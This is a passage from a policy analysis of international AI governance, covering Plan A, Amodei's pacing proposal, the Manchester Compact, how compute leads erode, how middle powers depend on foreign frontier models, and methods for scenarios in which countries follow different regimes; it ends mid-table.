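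Before accepting that, a government would want to know how the two sides would settle a dispute without destroying anything. Giving other countries the deciding vote might satisfy neither Washington nor Beijing. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks, because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably argue for weeks about whether a training run had become dangerous.

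The writers reply that they debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone designed one. They think open research and mutual deterrence would be much better than a secret race, even if governments had to improvise a solution to each dispute. That may be true once the deal exists, but it doesn't help much with getting the deal signed, because a cautious government will ask about the voting rules first.

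### Would they want the deal?

Friedman mainly objects that being able to verify an agreement doesn't make anyone want it. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks Washington would be least likely to accept those terms. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He also doubts that a president could reorganise privately owned data centres in a few years, since Congress, the courts and the states all have a say.

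The scenario deliberately assumes that the US chooses wisely, but other countries have to behave believably. Alexander thinks China might agree to a slowdown because it also fears disruption and is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit it. If China catches up instead, the writers expect the US to become keener on a deal, since a country that is losing ground has more reason to want one.

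The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that Plan A is likely, but considers it plausible enough to aim for. Friedman reports that individual writers put the chance of it happening at between 3% and 15%, and that their analysis gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together these figures imply a 2% to 8% chance of a deal that is still largely intact a decade later.

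A worldwide slowdown can become a partial one at a bad moment if the deal behind it collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that any race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. How much worse depends on the risk without a deal. If a race today were 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk were 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, a failed deal could raise it a lot. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to eliminate the compute for such a race before anyone can use it.

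### Amodei's plan for American law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from one country's law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he wrote that AI developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for American frontier developers with five elements:

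- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole

Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

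A Chinese developer wouldn't have to observe the wait, so Amodei combines his law with export controls and an effort to coordinate with China on safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chips and argues that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees about China, though he considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate.

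Amodei wants to preserve the American lead because it allows time for a slowdown. Plan A in *AI 2040* instead gives up the lead, letting dozens of companies around the world catch up, because China would otherwise have little reason to stay in the deal. Export controls could help an agreement by making a tie more attractive to Beijing, as Alexander's argument implies, or harm it by confirming Beijing's suspicion that American safety proposals are really about containment.

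The White House has already chosen a looser arrangement with American companies, the Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers six frontier developers and may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Like Amodei's law, the accord starts with American developers and can't directly slow companies in China.

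### The Manchester Compact

British law can do little to change how fast frontier AI advances, so Prime Minister Andy Burnham has started with diplomacy. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". It would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

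The G20 includes the US, China, the EU, India and Brazil, so the compact could cover far more of the world than an American law. However, none of its proposed elements limits how fast AI is developed, so a country could report every incident, pass every check and still move as fast as before.

The compact could still make a later slowdown easier to agree on by giving governments the same information about accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that heard this warning only from a rival might suspect a trick, but it would find the warning harder to dismiss if its own inspectors had seen the same failures.

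| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Effect on speed | Countries outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The US and China, then other countries with AI programmes or chip suppliers | Delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | Probably no new AI chips |
| Draft treaty to halt superintelligence | All members, led by the US and China | Stops progress until it is safe | No chips, and possible action against dangerous projects |
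| Amodei's law | Frontier developers in the US | Possible waits of 60 to 90 days | Export controls on China, plus talks |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members that agree to it | No speed limit | No penalty proposed so far |

Plan A is the only proposal with a detailed scenario of how events might unfold. In *Plan A* (2026), a list of suggestions for further work, Thomas Larsen, one of the proposal's writers, said that nobody had worked through a competing proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. A scenario for Amodei's law would have to show what Chinese developers do during each wait.

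### How long does the leader's lead last?

Suppose the leading country stops adding compute when it has 16 times as much as its rival, and the rival's compute doubles every year. The rival catches up after four doublings, which take four years.

Better algorithms shorten this, because they let the rival do more with the same chips. If they triple what each chip can achieve every year, the rival's effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6 times a year. In general:

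years to catch up = log(leader's advantage) ÷ log(rival's yearly growth)

That gives log 16 ÷ log 6, or about one and a half years.

The numbers are illustrative but plausible. Five American companies own about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies combined. Better algorithms are estimated to halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, which reduces it by a factor of 2.8 a year.

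| Rival's hardware | Algorithms stand still | Algorithms triple effective compute each year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 4 years | 1.5 years |
| Grows by half each year | 6.8 years | 1.8 years |
| Doesn't grow | Never catches up | 2.5 years |

Perfect chip controls would freeze the rival's hardware but gain only one extra year if algorithms kept improving at this pace. Slowing the spread of better algorithms would help more but be much harder to enforce, because an algorithm can be small enough to email.

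The same problem applies to cheating under Plan A. The declared data centres would start with about 66 times the computing power of a hidden project that had 1.5% of the world's chips. If the project got no new chips but better algorithms tripled its effective compute every year, it would reach the declared data centres' starting level in under four years. If algorithms raised its effective compute by only half each year, it would need about ten years. Alexander reports that, in the team's own more detailed calculation, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

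In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that Plan A should go further and restrict what AI researchers may publish. Other participants pointed out that the plan already includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The reader conceded that a restriction by one country alone also gives foreign governments a reason to invest more in their own research.

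### The world's delay equals the rival's lag

Catching up with the leader's old position may not be dangerous in itself. Suppose that superintelligence takes 36 times the leader's present effective compute, and that both countries would otherwise increase theirs sixfold each year. The leader would get there in two years. If it stops for good, a rival that was one and a half years behind gets there in about three and a half. The leader's stop therefore delays superintelligence by one and a half years, and the delay would be the same if superintelligence were ten years away.

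The leader loses less of its advantage in a short wait. If it stopped completely for 60 to 90 days, its advantage would shrink from 16 times to between 12 and 10 times. Amodei's proposal would shrink it less than that, since a company could continue research with its older models during the wait. But the losses would add up if every new generation required a wait and the US didn't rebuild its lead in between. In this example, about six waits of 90 days would use up the whole lead.

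Real leads may be shorter than compute figures imply. For the sevenfold American advantage in compute by location, the formula gives a lag of 13 months, but open-weight models lag by only four to seven months on cyber tests. A single 90-day wait would use up about half of that shorter lag.

### What the calculation leaves out

A rival that matches the leader's compute may still have weaker models, because model quality also depends on data and skilled researchers. The calculation also leaves out several spillovers through which the leader's actions affect the rival's growth.

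If American companies stopped training larger models, Chinese developers would have no newer ones to copy through distillation, which might lengthen the delay. But the chip factories would keep running, and if American companies cancelled their orders, other customers could buy those chips, probably at lower prices. Export controls would keep many of them out of China, but not out of the Gulf or other places where a developer might start a new frontier project. An American speed limit alone wouldn't close this gap, but Plan A does by requiring a licence for every chip buyer.

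Researchers and investors can move too. A law that covered only training on American soil would give companies a reason to train in data centres abroad, so it would also have to cover the training that American companies do in other countries.

The rival may also have its own reasons to slow down. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress because of industry constraints and government policy. If Beijing cares more about robots and factories than about reaching superintelligence first, it may not use an American pause to get ahead. The Chinese Communist Party also has reason to fear a technology that could threaten its control of the country. Some of China's effort is a response to American progress, so China could ease off if the US did. None of these reasons is certain enough to plan on, but a calculation that ignores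 all of them will tend to overstate how much a country would lose by slowing down.

### When a partial slowdown helps

A large lead helps most if the leader uses the time for safety work. A lead of a year and a half is enough to test models more thoroughly, fix some security flaws and perhaps find better ways to keep AI under control. If the leader publishes what it learns about control, the rival can use it too, and the slowdown makes both countries' AI safer. But a leader that only waits may mainly be letting a less careful developer reach the dangerous stage first.

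Controlling inputs helps if the rival has no substitute for them. This is more or less true of the most advanced chipmaking machines today, so restricting them could prolong a delay. Restrictions work less well against a rival that already has plenty of chips or can rent them abroad, and they become less useful as algorithms improve.

A partial slowdown is most likely to spread if countries share a fear of accidents. There was some sign of this fear in September 2026, when worries about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Around the time of Xi's visit, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline would not itself slow AI development, but it would give each government a way to find out whether the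 other fears the same things.

Where these conditions are missing, a slowdown mainly moves development elsewhere. This is clearest when the country slowing down isn't at the frontier. If Europe stopped all large training runs tomorrow, it would barely affect American and Chinese developers, and some European researchers would probably go to work for them. A European government could still have good reasons to stop a dangerous project at home, such as the risk of an accident. But to delay superintelligence, it would have to change what the American and Chinese governments do.

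## What changes for countries that depend on foreign frontier models?

The government of a country with no frontier developer can't set the pace of AI and has little say over who gets the best models. An advance that raises profits in the US can leave such a country with fewer jobs, less tax revenue and weaker security. How badly the country fares depends largely on what it sells to the AI industry and which models it can still get.

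### Jobs lost at home, profits made abroad

CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes two ways AI could shrink European tax revenue even while the economy grows. If American voice agents replace European call centres, the profits are earned outside Europe. Automation also shifts income from wages to company profits, which European governments often tax more lightly.

In an invented example, a German insurer pays its call-centre staff €40 million a year, and the state collects 40% of that, or €16 million, in taxes and social contributions. The insurer then replaces the staff with an American AI service that costs €10 million. If it keeps the €30 million saving as profit and pays 30% tax on it, the state gets back €9 million. The state is then €7 million worse off, before paying any unemployment benefits.

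A German AI supplier that made €5 million profit on the contract would have paid another €1.5 million in tax. So most of the loss comes from the shift from wages to profits, and a national AI champion would recover only a small part of it.

The loss is larger if the customer is foreign too. If the call centre had worked for an American insurer, the saving would also have gone to the US, and Germany would have lost the full €16 million.

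Some countries that depend on foreign models also earn money from AI's progress. According to an analysis by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix are together worth about $1.5 trillion, slightly more than all the technology companies in the Stoxx Europe 600 share index. South Korea's own models aren't as good as the best American ones, but AI data centres need its chips. Its tax revenue could rise in the same year that its call-centre workers lose their jobs to AI.

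### When attackers have better models

In September 2025 Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign that had used its Claude models to attack major targets around the world, breaking into several. CFG argues that defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers because defenders have to follow procurement, data protection and liability rules. Depending on foreign models adds to this disadvantage if defenders can't get the model the attackers use. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, waited about three months for access to Claude Mythos 5.

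The size of the gap depends on the attacker. If a criminal uses an open-weight model, a hospital in Lyon can download the same one, though it would need the staff and computing power to run it. The hospital is worse off against a foreign intelligence service with a closed frontier model, or a criminal who has bypassed such a model's safeguards.

CFG recommends full European control of AI for the most sensitive systems, adapted allied or open models for moderate risks, and ordinary commercial models for routine work. Full European control would protect the most sensitive systems from a foreign cut-off but could leave them with the weakest models, because European developers are behind the frontier.

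### A safety rule that costs access

A foreign developer can respond to a national safety rule by leaving the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting a country's testing rule costs a developer €100 million a year. If its customers there bring in €2 billion in profit, it will comply, and users elsewhere may get the improved model too. If they bring in €20 million, it will probably withdraw. People in the country then lose access to the unchanged model, but others can still use it to attack them.

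The EU has about 440 million consumers, so it is more like the first case. But even there, Negele and colleagues expect companies to offer different features in different regions if European rules seem unstable or too fragmented.

A small country can copy a rule that developers already follow in the EU, which adds little to their costs. It can also regulate the hospitals, banks and employers that use foreign models. Regulating these users wouldn't make the models safer, but it could prevent some of the harm without a foreign company's consent.

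### How far behind is Europe?

Negele and colleagues, a team led from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, reviewed about 300 publications and concluded in December 2025 that Europe was not prepared for AGI. These are some of their figures:

| | Europe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 6–12 months behind | The best American and Chinese models |
| Notable models released in 2024 | 3, excluding Google DeepMind | US 40, China 15 |
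| Share of world AI compute | About 5% | US about 75%, China 14% |
| Share of investment in AI start-ups, first half of 2024 | About 6% | More than $35 billion worldwide |
| Industrial electricity price, 2023 | 158% higher | US |

The earlier figure for Europe's share of funding is uncertain. CFG's later report gives 12% for early 2024, twice that figure, compared with 74% for the US. Europe's share is small by either estimate. The gap in models may also have changed since 2025.

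Negele and colleagues argue that even a short lag is expensive. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $10 billion by June 2025, while the French developer Mistral earned $30 million in 2024. They see this as a sign that the best models win most of the market. That may be right, but OpenAI also had a famous product and far more money, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from being a few months ahead.

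AI use also varies widely between European countries. In 2024, 24% of Danish firms used AI, but only 4% of Romanian firms did. A sudden loss of American models would disrupt more businesses in Denmark than in Romania, where the more immediate problem is that few firms use AI.

### Aligning with a superpower

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) concludes that most countries can't become technologically independent. It describes four strategies that could still give a middle power some control: align with one superpower, specialise in a bottleneck, hedge between suppliers, or share resources with other countries.

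The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the US. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and used its money and energy supply to negotiate for data centres and access to advanced models. Negele and colleagues report that the deal could let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. In return, the country has to invest in American data centres on a similar scale and bring its security standards into line with American ones.

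This works only while the superpower is willing to share. The Biden administration set limits on chip exports that covered 18 EU member states, though the US later revoked them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models cut off allies along with everyone else.

The US also leads Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories aim to secure AI supply chains from minerals to chips and models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). France initially opposed the idea, but the EU joined in late June 2026. That was within weeks of the order against Anthropic, so losing access to American models evidently didn't drive the EU away from Washington.

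Joining Pax Silica may restrict which other AI initiatives a country can join. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI. Under the draft, a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". China's new AI cooperation organisation seems to be the main target, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups. But the draft doesn't name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a joint project between, say, Europe and Japan. Reuters could not find out whether the US would send the letter.

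### Specialising in a bottleneck

The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC. Chatham House advises other countries to concentrate on one or two such strengths and to block foreign takeovers of them. It considers Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, a major strategic loss.

Europe would find it hard to use the ASML bottleneck as a threat. ASML gets important laser technology from its American subsidiary Cymer, so US export rules can apply to its machines. Europe also depends on the US for defence, cloud services and energy, and China could retaliate economically. Negele and colleagues therefore expect ASML to give Europe limited influence. It may be more useful for deterring an American cut-off than for demanding better terms.

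Brookings sees an opening in AI for factories and infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there, with 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems whose buyers care who controls the technology, even if it costs more.

Some versions of this strategy would run European industry on American frontier models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that this would make Europe more dependent. The risk depends largely on how easily a factory can switch models. A factory can bargain over price if its data and software work with any good model, but if they work with only one, the supplier can raise the price once the factory relies on it.

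### Hedging between suppliers

Japan buys American chips and cloud services while funding its own models. Chatham House thinks this approach suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise to combine different systems and no immediate threat that would force them to choose a side.

A second supplier helps only if it is likely to keep working when the first fails. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of cutting off a country in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If both suppliers are American and the only risk is an order that covers all American models, the chance is still 10%. A Chinese open-weight model that the country runs itself would give better protection than a second American subscription, even if it were somewhat weaker.

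The same problem can occur lower down the supply chain. Japan's Noetra project is building Japanese models for robots and industry, and it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Japan would own the models, but the US government would still have some control over the supply of new chips.

Hedging also carries political risks. Chatham House warns that mixing American, Chinese and European systems may make all three powers suspicious, especially in defence. The draft letter about Pax Silica suggests that Washington might go further and make countries choose.

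### Pooling resources

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. The team behind the paper includes researchers from Europe, Canada and South Korea, and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government.

Their economic argument is that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it, while the cost of running it does. Ten countries that each train a model pay ten times for much the same thing. If they train one together, they spend a tenth as much on training, and each pays only for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, on a computing cluster costing $20.6 billion.

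They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. The figure overstates the talent available to those countries, because it includes people such as an Indian-born researcher in California, who may not want to leave.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) roughly estimates that a serious attempt would cost $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million chips and the data centres to house them. His figure is much higher partly because it covers several years of work. Developers need chips for experiments and for running their own coding agents, as well as for training the final model.

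Abecassis and colleagues accept that staying at the frontier costs far more than one training run, but think better methods could replace some of that spending, as they did for DeepSeek. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work, because developers with more chips would probably find the new methods first. If he is right, public funding is far too low. Brookings reports that the EU and its members are offering up to €10 billion for large AI computing centres, while five American companies may together spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure and other capital in 2026.

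The coalition would also have to survive American pressure. Leicht imagines the US offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls in exchange for leaving. He suggests that members commit most of their money in a form they can't withdraw, though this might discourage some from joining.

Countries can work together on projects less ambitious than building a frontier model. CFG doubts that Europe can match the best American and Chinese developers, and recommends a joint research institute, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to work on making AI trustworthy. TRT World suggests that middle powers combine strengths such as energy, hardware, talent and access to their markets. Either plan could produce something useful even if the partners never caught up with the leading developers, though neither would guarantee access to a frontier model.

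### Is a frontier model worth owning?

The answer partly depends on whether models become a commodity, a product that buyers treat as interchangeable whoever makes it. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, combines this question with how much money it takes to build a competitive model:

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Having no frontier developer matters little, but Europe still relies on foreign clouds and chips |
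| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | An opening for companies that build applications |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Low | Its best scenario, because of its industry |
| Big AI | No | High | It has to manage its dependence |

A $500 billion project makes most commercial sense in Big AI, the only one of the four scenarios that justifies the current valuations of frontier developers. In Generic AI, it would produce something that other companies sell cheaply. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in every scenario, so specialising in chips and compute is safer than building a model.

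But a low price doesn't help a country that isn't allowed to buy. Models could be interchangeable for buyers in the US while a country under an export ban can't get any of them, just as an embargo can leave a country short of oil. A defence ministry might then want a national model even if the finance ministry considered it a waste of money. Open-weight models would weaken the case for building one, if governments still allowed their release.

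Gahntz recommends some policies for all or most of the scenarios, including rules that make AI systems work together and make it easier to change cloud provider. These rules would make hedging cheaper and answer part of Caffarra's objection to running European factories on American models.

### Do robust policies work in a divided world?

CFG recommends twenty policies that it expects to work in all five of its report's futures. Seven of its staff scored more than forty candidates on urgency, political support, difficulty and performance in each future. CFG acknowledges that the scores are subjective. The staff also scored each policy in one future at a time, as if the US, China and Europe were all in the same one.

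Suppose instead that the US keeps its best models at home and is in Take-off, where AI automates its own development. China is in an Arms Race and spends heavily to catch up. Europe has only older models, so its companies automate slowly, much as they would in Plateau.

One of the twenty policies is to prepare the tax system for automation. CFG rates this as less urgent in Plateau, because few people lose their jobs to AI. In the divided world, American companies that use the best models can take customers from European ones. A Spanish software company could lose its clients and stop paying tax without having automated anything. The policy is still good and becomes urgent, but higher taxes on European companies would not reach the American profits. A tax on AI sales to European customers might, though CFG warns that AI taxes could slow adoption and increase tension with foreign suppliers.

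CFG also recommends special zones where companies can quickly get permits and electricity for data centres. Private investors would pay for most of the construction, so they would decide whom the data centres serve. In the divided world, the highest bidders might be American companies that want more capacity for their own research. If Washington kept scarce chips at home, the zones could stand half empty. The policy would work better if developers had to reserve some capacity for European users, but this would not help if they couldn't get the chips.

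A third policy is to develop ways of checking whether countries keep their AI agreements, with Europe as a neutral inspector. CFG calls this essential in Arms Race and Diplomacy, and says it needs the support of both the US and China. In the divided world, the US is far ahead and has little reason to let inspectors in. China would gain from inspections but could offer less in return. Europe might spend years building a system that neither country uses, though Europe could still use the technology to monitor its own data centres.

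Two of CFG's other recommendations, hiring AI experts into government and improving cyber defence, make more sense. European governments can start on both without American or Chinese consent, and both become more valuable when the best models are abroad. Even with older models, a hospital can fix known security flaws and keep backups, and officials who understand AI can tell the government sooner how far behind it is.

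## How can scenarios represent several regimes at once?

Scenario writers can give each jurisdiction its own settings, link a global storyline to local ones, list every combination of regimes and remove the impossible ones, or have people play the governments in a game. The time needed varies widely, from the years climate researchers spent on country-by-country figures to about a day for a game. A small team can get much of the benefit from a short list of regimes and a few written rules about which ones can coexist.

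### Climate pathways with figures for each country

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five storylines about how societies might develop by 2100. Climate researchers combine them with projections of greenhouse gases. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues explain in *The roads ahead* (2015) that they began with the outcomes they wanted to cover, which were how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. Four pathways cover the combinations of high and low difficulty, and the fifth has moderate difficulty on both.

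Two of the five pathways are about divergence. In SSP3, nationalism and regional conflict lead countries to restrict trade and put their own security first. In SSP4, a gap widens between a well-educated, internationally connected society and poorer societies that rely on low-tech labour. This gap exists within countries as well as between them.

Countries can differ in the other pathways too, as the settings for growth show:

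| Pathway | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | High in low- and middle-income countries, medium in high-income ones |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium and uneven |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Slow |
| SSP4, inequality | Low in low-income countries, medium elsewhere |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | High |

A scenario about rivalry doesn't necessarily give the rivals separate settings. SSP3, which describes a divided world, has one growth setting for all countries, while the cooperative SSP1 has two. SSP3 does separate countries on population, with high birth rates in poorer countries and low ones in rich countries.

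Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017), in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas*, describe how researchers turned the storylines into numbers:

1. Experts wrote a table of settings, such as "high" or "low", for each pathway, often with separate entries for groups of countries.
2. Demographers projected each country's population by age, sex and education.
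3. Three teams of economists used those figures to project GDP, two of them by country and one for 32 regions.
4. Six modelling teams worked out the resulting energy use, land use and emissions.

They then added climate policies, with different starting dates for different regions. In SSP1 and SSP4, all regions cooperate from 2020. In SSP3, richer regions join a global effort between 2020 and 2040, and poorer ones between 2030 and 2050. None of the models tested on SSP3 could reach a target roughly in line with 2°C of warming. Late joining is one reason, and SSP3's slow technological change and wasteful energy use are others. Riahi and colleagues warn that a model's failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists.

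Scenario writers could easily borrow joining dates for AI. For example, a scenario could have the US license frontier training from 2028 and China from 2031, and describe what happens in the three years between.

### The assumption that poor countries catch up

The country figures depend heavily on the assumption that poorer countries grow faster because copying a technology is cheaper than inventing it. Dellink's *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure* bases its GDP projections on this assumption, called convergence. In the SSP models, how fast poorer countries catch up also depends on education.

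Buhaug and Vestby (2019) argue in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* that this makes even the gloomy pathways too optimistic. Three economic teams each made projections for the five pathways, and in 14 of the 15 sets, poor countries strongly catch up with rich ones. The exception is one team's version of SSP3, which held school enrolment rates at their 2010 levels.

Growth in these projections is much faster than it has been historically. Buhaug and Vestby found that the twelve countries with incomes below $1,000 per person in 2013 had grown by an average of 0.1% a year since 1970, but one set of SSP3 projections has them growing by 3.2% a year until 2100. Over the 87 years from 2013 to 2100, growth of 0.1% a year would raise income by about 9%, while growth of 3.2% would multiply it by more than fifteen.

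The storylines mention war and weak government, but the growth models leave them out. *The ‘conflict trap’ reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways* simulates armed conflict and growth together, and finds that including conflict lowers expected income by 25% on average across countries. The reduction is especially large for SSP3 and SSP4.

More recent figures keep the same basic approach. Dellink (2024) covers 192 countries with a largely unchanged method, but improves the rule for how investment converges. Crespo Cuaresma (2024), who leads another of the economic teams, also assumes, based on historical data, that investment converges worldwide.

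A set of AI scenarios could easily repeat the mistake. If a modeller assumed that countries with low AI use catch up at the average historical speed, Kenya would approach the American level in every scenario, including the one about fragmentation. Kenyan officials then couldn't use the set to prepare for a lasting gap. At least one scenario should therefore have the gap persist and give a reason, such as AI systems that don't support local languages or are too expensive.

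O'Neill and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that a global storyline may be the wrong place to start if a country's ability to adapt depends mainly on local conditions. They still think it helps, because energy prices, trade and foreign technology affect local conditions, and because researchers need some way to choose their local assumptions. Their argument is probably stronger for AI than for climate adaptation, since so many countries use the same few models and chips.

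The main drawback is the time this takes. IIASA, an Austrian research institute, began to quantify the pathways in 2011, and the overview by Riahi and colleagues came out about six years later. Updated population and GDP figures followed in 2025. AI forecasters have moved their dates by more than a year within a few months, so a six-year project would be out of date long before it finished. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) extends the existing pathways to digital technology, which is quicker than starting again. A team could save even more time by writing the table of high and low settings for each jurisdiction and skipping the modelling.

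### Linking global politics to the workplace

Many AI scenarios describe either world politics or jobs. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, joined the two for CEPS, a Brussels think tank. They brought 21 experts together for two days to discuss Europe in 2045, using four axes:

| Level | Axis | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| World | AI governance | Coordinated or fragmented |
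| World | Research and development | Led by the market or by governments |
| Workplace | AI capability | Exponential growth or levelling off |
| Workplace | Effect on work | Automates it or helps people do it |

The world and workplace levels each have four scenarios, so there are 16 ways to pair them. One group of experts developed the world scenarios, another developed the workplace scenarios, and each checked the other's logic. Participants then voted on which workplace scenario was most likely to follow from each world scenario, and which world scenario was most likely to have led to each workplace scenario.

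In the votes, most participants linked market-led research to rapid progress and automation, and government-led research to slower progress and AI that assists workers. A minority argued that governments could also make rapid progress if they pooled their resources.

The votes didn't settle whether governance would be coordinated or fragmented, so the organisers chose to pair coordination with rapid automation, and fragmentation with slower, more worker-friendly AI. They reversed the obvious pairing to avoid having one utopia and one dystopia. This probably made for a better discussion, but the pairing isn't evidence that fragmentation protects jobs.

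Each future has one regime for the whole world. Even in the fragmented one, where governments adapt AI to local values, AI mostly assists workers in every country.

The organisers could fix this with a small change, by asking the linking question once for each jurisdiction. For example, they could ask what happens to office work in the US, in China, in the EU and in Kenya if governance is fragmented and governments lead research. With four world scenarios and four jurisdictions, participants would answer 16 questions instead of four. That might add an afternoon to the workshop and the cost of inviting people who know Chinese and Kenyan workplaces.

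### Removing combinations that cannot coexist

GO-Science and CFG both used morphological analysis to discard incoherent combinations. The method can also cover countries in different regimes if a team treats "the EU's regime" and "China's regime" as separate variables.

The choice of variables matters as much as the removals. CFG began with 25 candidates and kept nine, partly by dropping those that mostly follow from others. Rapid uptake of AI and job losses both went for this reason. That is sensible for a set about frontier development, but countries differ a great deal on exactly these two. (The job-loss candidate also used American unemployment as its measure, so it would have made one country stand in for the rest.)

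Ruling out one pair of answers to two of CFG's nine yes-or-no questions eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. CFG removed scenarios with an arms race but no automated AI research because it thought governments would be unlikely to race without the prospect of very rapid gains. It also left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible but less useful to policymakers, so readers can't infer from their absence how likely they are.

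Another removal could hide a difference between countries. CFG assumed that, without an international agreement, two conditions can't both hold: one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. That is true if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, the leading American one would be behind, which also counts as "less than a year ahead". CFG's explanation of the rule describes the American lead as at least a year, which doesn't match its definition. Taken literally, the rule excludes a Chinese front-runner, although no one has argued that one is impossible.

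The method needs little more than a spreadsheet, but making the judgements carefully takes time. CFG's whole project, including feedback from 20 outside experts, took about eight months.

### Games in which each team plays a government

In a policy game, the players' choices produce different regimes. In each round, which might represent a year or two, the teams negotiate and decide what to do. The organisers work out the consequences, and after the last round everyone discusses why events went as they did.

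The best-known AI example is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions over four years. In these sessions, races between the teams tended to be destabilising, and cooperation between governments was important for avoiding catastrophe. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them. Cybersecurity also came up repeatedly.

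These results are better as a source of ideas than as estimates of what real governments would do. They rest on facilitators' observations of players who don't face voters, generals or shareholders. The designers also decide how dangerous a rushed AI system is, so the finding that races often end badly partly repeats their assumption. The trouble with agreements is more informative, because it depends on how players behave once they have signed one and begin to doubt the other side.

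A game also leaves out any country that nobody plays. If there are only American and Chinese teams, the facilitator decides what Europe does. Adding a European team and one for several smaller countries would require more players but would show when those countries have bargaining power. The organisers could record each team's regime after every round, then run the game again from the same starting position with different players. A mix of regimes that kept appearing would deserve a written scenario, because it would be less likely to reflect one stubborn player.

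### An illustration with 81 worlds

The following example is an illustration, with invented rules, of how a small team could build mixed-regime worlds for 2030. It has four places: the US, China, the EU, and a group of middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Each is in one of three regimes:

- **Racing:** its developers build frontier models as fast as they can, and no regulator can hold them up.
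- **Licensed:** its developers need a regulator's approval to train each frontier model, and the regulator tests the result.
- **Dependent:** it has no frontier developer and uses foreign models.

Four places with three possible regimes each give 3^4 = 81 combinations. Four rules reduce the number:

| Rule | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
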